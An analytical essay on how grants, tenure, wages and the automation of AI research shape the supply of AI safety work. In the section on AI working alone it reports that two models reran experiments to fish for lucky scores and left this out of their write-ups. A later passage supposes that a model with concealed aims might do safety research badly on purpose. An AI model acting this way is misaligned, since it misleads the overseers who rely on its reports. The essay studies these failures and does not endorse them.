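Professors largely choose their own topics, so a university can gain a safety researcher when one of them switches to safety, without creating a post or matching a lab's salary. That decision depends partly on how other academics will judge the results and who will fund the work.

### What universities reward

In the United States, a new assistant professor usually has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. A committee looks at her papers, in computer science mainly those at the leading conferences, and at how often other researchers cite them. It also asks senior people in her field for letters, and considers her grants and where her students have found jobs.

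Safety papers make up a rising share of papers at the leading conferences, but this may be because researchers are submitting more of them, not because reviewers favour them. ICLR, one of these conferences, makes rejected submissions public, so someone could compare acceptance rates by topic, but no careful comparison seems to exist.

Citations probably favour safety, at least if safety is defined broadly. ETO, the Georgetown data project, found that safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had roughly twice as many citations on average as AI articles in general. A few famous papers can raise this average a lot, and those papers tend to be ones that capabilities researchers also use. Anyone building an assistant may cite a paper on training with human feedback, but far fewer people are interested in a paper on containing a model that is trying to escape. A professor trying to maximise citations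 would therefore choose the safety topics with the largest spillovers into capabilities.

Other safety work fits the academic system badly. A team that finds a way to get bioweapon instructions out of a model can't responsibly publish all the details. A team that spends a year looking for hidden goals in a model and finds none will have trouble getting the result into a conference. Safety researchers also post much of their work on forums such as LessWrong, which most tenure committees ignore.

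There is even less evidence on faculty hiring. Nobody appears to have counted how many university posts go to safety researchers, or checked whether candidates who work on safety do better or worse than others with similar records. One likely disadvantage is that the field has few senior professors to write recommendation letters. Student placement gives a supervisor no particular reason to prefer safety either, since our doctoral student's supervisor can list her as a success whichever of her five offers she accepts.

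### The price of a new topic

The best estimate of what it costs to redirect scientists comes from American medical research. Most applicants to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) choose their own projects, but the NIH also sets money aside for particular topics and invites applications. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money compensates scientists for working on an unfamiliar topic.

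Myers paired each scientist with each invitation, producing more than 20 million pairs. For each pair, the data show whether the scientist applied, how much money the NIH had set aside and how similar the topic was to the scientist's earlier papers. A text-matching program scored similarity, giving extra weight to rare terms that appeared in both documents. Scientists applied to only about one invitation in 1,800.

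In simplified form, a scientist's expected gain from applying is

V = W(p, n, s) − C(s)

Here p is the money set aside, n is the number of rivals the scientist expects, and s is the closeness of the topic. W is the expected award. C is the cost of applying, including any new equipment and skills, and it falls as the topic gets closer. More money raises W but also attracts rivals, so a simple comparison would understate how much scientists respond to money. To correct for this, Myers predicted how many people would apply to each invitation and held that number constant. In one version of the analysis, the correction raises the estimated effect of money by about 70 percent. Even then, a one-standard-deviation increase in closeness raised the chance of applying about four times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money.

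Myers's main result is that a scientist needs about four times the expected funding to accept a topic one standard deviation further from past work. An abstract of the 2018 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year and describes the change of topic as "qualitatively small". In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about average in distance. The scientist would need the fourfold increase to take the second project instead of the first.

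A funder can raise an applicant's expected funding by improving the odds as well as by enlarging the grant. A 20 percent chance of a $300,000 grant is worth $60,000 on average, and an 80 percent chance is worth $240,000. A new safety programme with plenty of money and few applicants could therefore attract researchers even with grants of ordinary size, but only until others noticed and their applications lowered the odds.

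Targeted funding mostly reaches researchers who already work on related topics. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 percent of scientists whose work was closest to the funded topic raised the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. A call for safety research would probably draw many applications from people who study model robustness or interpretability, and few from people who design faster training methods.

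Redirecting an AI researcher should be cheaper than redirecting a biologist. Biomedical lab equipment often costs over $100,000 apiece, whereas someone who moves from work on efficient training to work on alignment training can keep the same chips and much of the same code. Safety's share of conference papers also rose more than fivefold in three years without anyone quadrupling those researchers' funding. Estimates of the price of redirecting scientists based on the NIH's invitations may be too high, because its staff used the invitations to fill gaps that scientists had left, perhaps for good reasons. But Myers points out that lobbying by patients' groups also influenced the choice of topics, and probably favoured promising ones.

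Some researchers change direction for reasons that have little to do with grants. Bengio already had tenure and a Turing Award when ChatGPT appeared, and he writes that he could no longer reconcile his work with what he then knew of the risks. A funder who started a safety programme in 2023 would have seen many researchers arrive and might have credited its grants for a change that ChatGPT had caused.

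Targeted grants may still be a good investment given Myers's findings, because they attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of directing research. But beginners look cheaper to recruit than established scientists, since they have no old topic to give up. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, including tuition and overheads, the $1 million needed to move one biomedical scientist to a nearby topic would support ten students for a year. Each student would need about five years to finish, and someone would have to supervise them.

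### Grants that tolerate failure

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. They gave him the grant but advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all the money into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the results. If the experiments had gone badly, the NIH would probably have ended his funding after a few years.

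In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) asked whether funding that gives scientists more time and freedom leads to more work of this kind. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research foundation, appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change projects as they like. Scientists who aren't renewed get two more years of funding while they look for other support. A typical NIH grant at the time lasted three to five years and paid for a project planned in advance.

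Azoulay and his co-authors compared changes over time in the output of 69 HHMI scientists and 348 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who mostly relied on NIH funding, giving more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI scientists. HHMI funding raised the number of papers by 39 percent and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1 percent. HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. They also changed topics more, judging by the keywords on their papers, which overlapped with those on their earlier work about 10 percent less than the prizewinners' did.

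HHMI may still have picked people who were about to try something new. But Azoulay and colleagues note that universities nominate candidates, so adventurous scientists can't simply apply. The extra failures are also hard to explain if HHMI only chose people who were going to succeed anyway. HHMI's scientists did have more money, though, and they didn't produce more papers per dollar.

Long-term, unrestricted funding like HHMI's suits alignment research, where most approaches may fail. A one-year grant pushes researchers towards projects that are certain to yield a paper. But the benefits of HHMI's funding took four or five years to show, which is a long time for a funder who expects dangerous AI within the decade. Unrestricted money also might not go to safety work, since a machine-learning professor with seven years of it could explore either alignment or a new way of training larger models.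 A safety funder would have to restrict the subject but let researchers choose their projects within it.

Later evidence suggests that longer grants alone encourage risk-taking less than the HHMI results imply. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at about 150 American research institutions how a hypothetical grant, with its size and length varied at random, would change their work. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on untenured professors, presumably because they still had to earn tenure. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing work, while smaller ones made them more likely to try something unrelated.

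All of these effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent changed the chance that a professor would pick a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors also cared much more about money than time, and would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year. They may use a real grant differently from how they say they would use an imaginary one. HHMI also changed several things at once, including how it judged failure. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design matters mostly because it affects who applies.

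If so, bigger safety grants may be a poor way to convert tenured capabilities researchers, because most applicants will already have wanted to do the work. The grants can still be useful, since some applicants may lack only the money to start.

### When money raises pay

A sudden increase in safety funding could also go into higher salaries without producing much more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) pointed out that most research spending is pay and that the number of trained scientists changes slowly. Using American wage data, Goolsbee found that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates of the spending's effects that ignored these wage increases may have been 30 to 50 percent too high.

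Suppose 1,000 safety researchers earn $200,000 each, and funders raise total salary spending from $200 million to $300 million. At the old salary, the larger budget would pay for 500 more people. If competition for staff pushes the salary up to $250,000, it would pay for only 200 more. If no more qualified people exist, the extra money would only raise the salary to $300,000.

Goolsbee also found that public money crowds out private research, because companies have to pay the higher wages too. This is usually a drawback in research policy, but a safety funder might welcome it if the people came from capabilities teams. However, safety grants are far too small to raise the pay of AI researchers in general. They are more likely to raise the pay of the few experienced people who can supervise safety work, and to move them from one safety organization to another.

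Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, accepts that Goolsbee's concern applies in the short run but thinks the supply of researchers can grow, especially when a country admits foreign ones. Training more researchers carries less risk, since more competition for jobs tends to lower the cost of research. It works less well if the new researchers "leak out" into other activities, which for safety researchers could easily mean capabilities jobs.

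The wage problem probably affects university grants less than grants to nonprofits. The NSF normally pays no more than two months of a professor's salary a year, and most of the rest of a grant goes to students, postdoctoral researchers and equipment. Universities generally set students' pay on a common scale and have many more applicants than places. An extra $1 million should therefore fund more students, as long as professors have time to supervise them.

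### Safety grants since 2023

Governments and foundations have started several AI safety programmes since 2023, besides the compute grants and Britain's Alignment Project. The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also helped pay for the NSF's programme.

| Programme | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | $10.9 million in first awards | University teams |
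| Britain, Systemic AI Safety Grants, 2024 | £8.5 million announced | Projects on risks across society, up to £200,000 each at first |
| Britain's research agency ARIA, Safeguarded AI, 2024 | £59 million planned | Universities and companies working on mathematical guarantees of safety |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety science, 2025 | $10 million | 27 projects |
| Open Philanthropy, call for technical research, 2025 | $40 million planned | Academics, nonprofits and independent researchers |

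With the Alignment Project's £27 million, these come to about £140 million over several years. OpenAI's London office spent nearly twice as much on pay in 2025 alone.

The individual grants are also small compared with Myers's estimate. The Schmidt Sciences projects got about $370,000 each on average. If a project lasts two years, that is $185,000 a year, which is enough to fund a student or two but far less than the extra $1 million it took to get a biomedical scientist to change direction slightly. Even if AI researchers are five times as easy to redirect, grants of this size would mostly attract people who were already close to the subject.

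That makes relabelling likely. A control engineer who has spent ten years on guarantees for self-driving cars could qualify for the NSF's call for safe learning systems without changing topic. If she would otherwise have had no funding, the grant produces more safety research. If an ordinary NSF grant would have funded the same project, the safety programme in effect frees that money for other work, which may have nothing to do with safety.

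None of these funders seems to have published how many of its recipients were new to safety, or what happened to applicants it narrowly rejected. The programmes have produced papers, but it isn't clear which ones the recipients would have written anyway. Only about one in six of the safety conference papers checked for 2026 had a link to a known safety organization or funder, so dedicated grants probably didn't pay for most of the field's recent growth.

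Funders could check at little cost whether their grants move researchers into safety, since they already have the proposals. They could use text matching like Myers's to measure how much each proposal differs from the applicant's earlier papers. They could then compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed, and see whether the winners' papers moved towards safety and stayed there after the grant ended. A winner who returns to work on efficient training in the fourth year has done some safety research but hasn't moved into the field.

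Application rules can also discourage relabelling. One NIH grant call requires applicants to describe how the project changes the direction of their research, and forbids them to include preliminary data, so someone who has already done half the work loses the usual advantage over a newcomer. A safety funder that copied these rules would get more newcomers and presumably more failed projects. It would also turn away experienced safety researchers and need a separate programme for them.

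### Professors and graduates who leave

Companies are hiring academics away from universities while funders try to draw them into safety. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that 21 percent of new AI PhD graduates went into industry in 2004 and almost 70 percent in 2020. Companies were also hiring eight times as many AI professors as in 2006. Stanford's AI Index put industry's share of new PhD graduates at 71 percent in 2022, with 20 percent going to universities, so the shift may have levelled off before the 2025 bidding for AI researchers. There are no comparable figures for the past two years.

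These departures limit how much academic grants can add to safety research. Suppose a grant pays a professor to train ten doctoral students in alignment, and seven of them go to companies. Those seven add to safety research only if the companies put them on safety teams. The other three may become professors or join nonprofits, and could train or supervise more people.

Between 2004 and 2018, AI professors left North American universities in unprecedented numbers. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) found that students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was clear when the departing professors had tenure, taught at top universities or worked on deep learning, the method behind today's models. The explanation that best fits the data is that students learned less about AI. Further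 tests suggest that troubles in the city or the university, which might also have driven professors away, were unlikely to explain the result.

Startups are a poor measure of safety work, since most AI startups aim to make something work better. By itself, this finding could mean that the departures slowed capabilities work a little. The likely cause, that students learn less when an expert leaves, matters more here. If that is the cause, a university that loses its only alignment professor will probably produce fewer alignment researchers, even if she continues to do excellent safety research at a lab.

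In Simon Business School's interview *The AI brain drain*, Gofman said that a professor's departure had no measurable effect on startups when the university hired a replacement with similar credentials. A good university can usually do that for a common specialty such as efficient training. It would be much harder, and sometimes nearly impossible, in a neglected part of safety such as AI control, which few professors teach. A funder that wants to keep safety professors in universities could therefore concentrate on posts in these neglected areas.

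In September 2026, after colleagues had left Stanford and the University of Texas for the labs, Frazier and Chandar gave a broader reason to stay in academia. They use the term "Silicon Tower" for the growing concentration of AI expertise in companies, and warn that society could lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the labs build. A legislator who wants to know whether a company's safety claims are true needs to ask someone who understands the systems and doesn't own shares in the company.

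Frazier and Chandar's argument for staying in academia is strongest for people who evaluate the labs, advise governments or teach. Frazier works on law and Chandar on economics, so neither gives up as much by staying as a researcher who needs access to unreleased models. Universities aren't fully independent, since many AI groups rely on companies for money, computing credits and jobs for their students. A professor who turns down a lab keeps her expertise available to the public, but she doesn't add to safety research if she spends the next ten years making training cheaper.

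## Does the split matter when AI does much of the research?

Fellowships, compute grants and academic funding are meant to change what human researchers work on. But AI systems now do much of the work at the frontier labs, and a manager can move them from capabilities to safety without matching a salary or persuading anyone. How much researchers' choices still matter depends on what AI can do without those researchers.

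### How much of the research AI does

In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, 凤凰网 reports. The figure comes from an index that uses Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. Epoch AI itself has rated more than sixty AI research tasks on this scale. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs no human involvement. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of it.

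To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

Claude did much of the rating of its own work, and a second copy may share the first one's blind spots. Written records also miss some of what people do, such as deciding over lunch to drop a project. And a task counts as led by Claude once it passes a threshold, even if the person's part has shrunk only slightly. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the work across it.

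Output is another possible measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must still have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. In a survey of technical staff, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies showing that people overestimated how much AI helped them.

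### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

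Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

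Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment for the work. Its conclusion surprised some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

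### What happened when AI worked alone

Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a research project from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them for a new way to improve a language model after pretraining. Epoch compared their work with a recent human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper describing that method.

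GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Sol seems to have got this gain by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until a run scored better by chance. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better but still fell short of the human method.

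This was a single problem, and Owen and Bye think recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. The agents did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding. A researcher who chooses the question and throws out the bad results can work much faster with AI, even if the same AI left alone for a week would produce a misleading paper.

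### What one more researcher adds

Suppose that research output depends on labour, L, and compute, C:

output = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponents are illustrative and make labour slightly more important than compute. Doubling a safety team's labour with the same compute raises output by about 46 percent, because 2^0.55 is 1.46. Doubling only its compute raises output by 37 percent, and doubling both doubles output.

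The formula lets people make up for missing chips fairly easily, by designing better experiments for instance. If they can do so only to a limited extent, a better formula might be

output = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/C)

If they can't do so at all, output is the smaller of L and C. In the table, L and C both start at 1 and compute stays fixed.

| How far labour can replace compute | Output with twice the labour | Output with ten times the labour |
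|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.46 | 3.55 |
| To a limited extent | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| Not at all | 1 | 1 |

The top two rows show similar results for doubling a team's staff, but they differ much more for AI, which could multiply labour by ten or a hundred. In the middle row, no amount of labour could raise output above 2.2 times its starting level. In the bottom row, a team gains only from adding whichever it is short of, people or compute.

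*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. That counts against the bottom row, at least for capabilities work, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

Cotra (2026) uses a similar formula in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much labour AI is already adding. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation. A model's abilities depend on the compute used to train it and the quality of the methods. If overall progress is twice as fast and only the methods have sped up, the methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Assuming labour and compute matter equally in finding new methods, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries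 also run out sooner, so Cotra's best guess is that labour is now about ten times what it was.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which fits Cotra's figure, but such reports can be unreliable. When an earlier survey of the company's staff suggested a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. Cotra's figure also depends on METR's estimate, so it would be much lower if the true acceleration were 1.4 times.

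### Does AI multiply people or replace them?

A tenfold rise in labour could make human researchers either more or less important, depending on how AI produces it. A safety team of 50 people might do the work of 500 because AI makes each person ten times as productive, or because the people work as before and agents that need no supervision do the work of another 450. The table uses the Cobb-Douglas formula and assumes that twice the compute runs twice as many unsupervised agents.

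| | Gain from doubling the people | Gain from doubling the compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes each person ten times as productive | 46% | 37% |
| Unsupervised agents do the work of another 450 people | 5% | 94% |

If AI multiplies each researcher's output, hiring another researcher increases total research by the same percentage as before, but by about 3.5 times as much in absolute terms. If AI agents work on their own, hiring adds little, and the split between safety and capabilities research depends on how chips are divided between them.

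### The case that people matter less

In that second situation, the people who allocate compute would largely determine how much safety research gets done. Safety research received about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in July, and a manager could raise that to 12 percent within days by reassigning chips, without waiting for anyone to retrain. Agents aren't influenced by the pay gaps and prestige that steer human researchers.

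Researchers would also lose bargaining power. OpenAI's staff have influenced its politics because the best machine-learning scientists are so hard to replace. A lab that could continue with half of them would have less reason to listen to them. If our doctoral student turned down the pretraining team, she would hardly slow it. Her choice would matter mainly if it gave her some say in what the lab's agents work on. A government that wanted more safety research might achieve more by regulating compute than by paying for fellowships.

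Timing strengthens this case. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the year's end. A doctoral student who starts now would finish in about 2031. But a share that rose from under 1 to 26 percent in six months could grow more slowly once only the hardest tasks remain, and Epoch AI's test suggests that some of those are still very hard for AI.

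### The case that people matter more

For now, AI at Anthropic seems mostly to multiply what researchers can do, since a human supervises even the tasks Claude leads. If AI takes over routine research, progress will depend increasingly on whoever chooses the questions and checks the answers.

Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days: one to choose the question, eight to run the experiments and one to check the results. If AI does the experiments almost instantly, she can finish five projects in those ten days. If misleading write-ups force her to spend two days checking each project, she finishes only a little over three. Faster AI can't raise either number. She could finish more only by choosing or checking faster, or by handing those jobs to AI as well.

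The same reasoning casts doubt on the figures for code. A commenter on Kwa's calculation calculated that if coding once took half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, researchers could at most double the amount of code they use. Eight times as much code would then mean that researchers have found ways to do less of the other work, or that much of the code is worth little.

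Labs already have far more AI work than people can read. Each week Anthropic's automated monitoring picks out about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' activity for a closer look, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer, according to 凤凰网. AI does the rest of the checking. AI checking may be good enough for spotting an agent that deletes the wrong file, but it is less reassuring for judging whether a new alignment method works, because the agent doing the checking might have the same fault as the one that did the research.

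### What employers want

Employers mostly expect judgement to become scarcer. In the MATS interviews of late 2025, organizations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people who can pick promising questions and direct AI systems. Most of the technical organizations still preferred researchers who could run experiments quickly within an existing programme, but a majority thought people who create new lines of research would become more valuable within two years.

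They had already seen AI help experienced staff more. Senior engineers notice when AI has designed a program badly and tell it what to fix, whereas junior ones often accept what it produces and leave code that someone has to rewrite. AI can also do many of the tasks that newcomers once learned on. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI completes about half the time. These tasks would have taken a skilled person four minutes in 2023 and about 12 hours by early 2026.

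The interviewees also distinguished between two jobs at the frontier labs, researching new safety ideas and building those ideas into products. An engineer in the second job has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Labs usually give this work to experienced engineers they already employ, so a recent fellow has little chance of getting it.

The interviews record expectations, and MATS has not formally checked its 2024 forecasts. Most employers would also say, in any year, that they want good judgement. But their expectations point to a problem, because people usually develop judgement by doing junior work under supervision, and safety organizations already have too few people who can mentor. An employer that replaces its juniors with AI agents saves money now but leaves the field with fewer senior researchers in five years. That matters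 less to someone who expects AI to have good judgement by then.

### Is safety research harder to automate?

If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, the balance between them gets worse even if nobody changes jobs. No one seems to have directly compared the two speedups, and there are reasons to expect either kind of research to be easier to automate.

Some safety research suits AI very well. In the Anthropic experiment, nine agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap on a problem with a clear score, which let them try many ideas and keep what worked. Attempts to break a model's safeguards are similar, since an attack either succeeds or fails. Safety research also often needs less compute than training frontier models, so it may gain more from extra labour. If the exponent on labour were 0.7 for safety and 0.5 for capabilities, ten times the labour would multiply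 safety output by 5.0 and capabilities output by 3.2.

Other safety questions, such as whether a model conceals its aims, have no agreed measure of success. A pretraining researcher, by contrast, can measure how well a model predicts text and knows fairly soon whether a change helped. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and much of capabilities work fits that description better than these safety questions do. The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and alignment research still needs a lot of new ideas.

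Mistakes are also harder to catch in safety research. If an agent exaggerates how well a new training method works, the lab finds out when the next model is no better, but if it exaggerates how well a test for deception works, the lab may find out only after releasing a deceptive model. When Sol and Fable 5 inflated their results on an ordinary machine-learning problem, Epoch AI's staff could compare those results with a known answer, which most alignment problems don't have. A model with concealed aims might also have a reason to do safety research badly, so trusting AI is riskiest on the questions where people most need its help.

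AI will probably speed up safety problems that have clear scores about as much as it speeds up capabilities research, and other safety problems less. Suppose it multiplies labour by ten in capabilities research and by three in safety research. With the original exponents and fixed compute, capabilities output grows by a factor of 3.5 and safety output by a factor of 1.8. For safety output to keep pace without more chips, the lab would need 3.3 times as many safety researchers. Slow automation of safety research is therefore a reason to recruit more people into it, as long as they work on what AI does badly.

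Two inexpensive measurements would help settle the question. Anthropic could publish its index separately for safety and capabilities tasks. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test and could include an alignment method that the models haven't seen.
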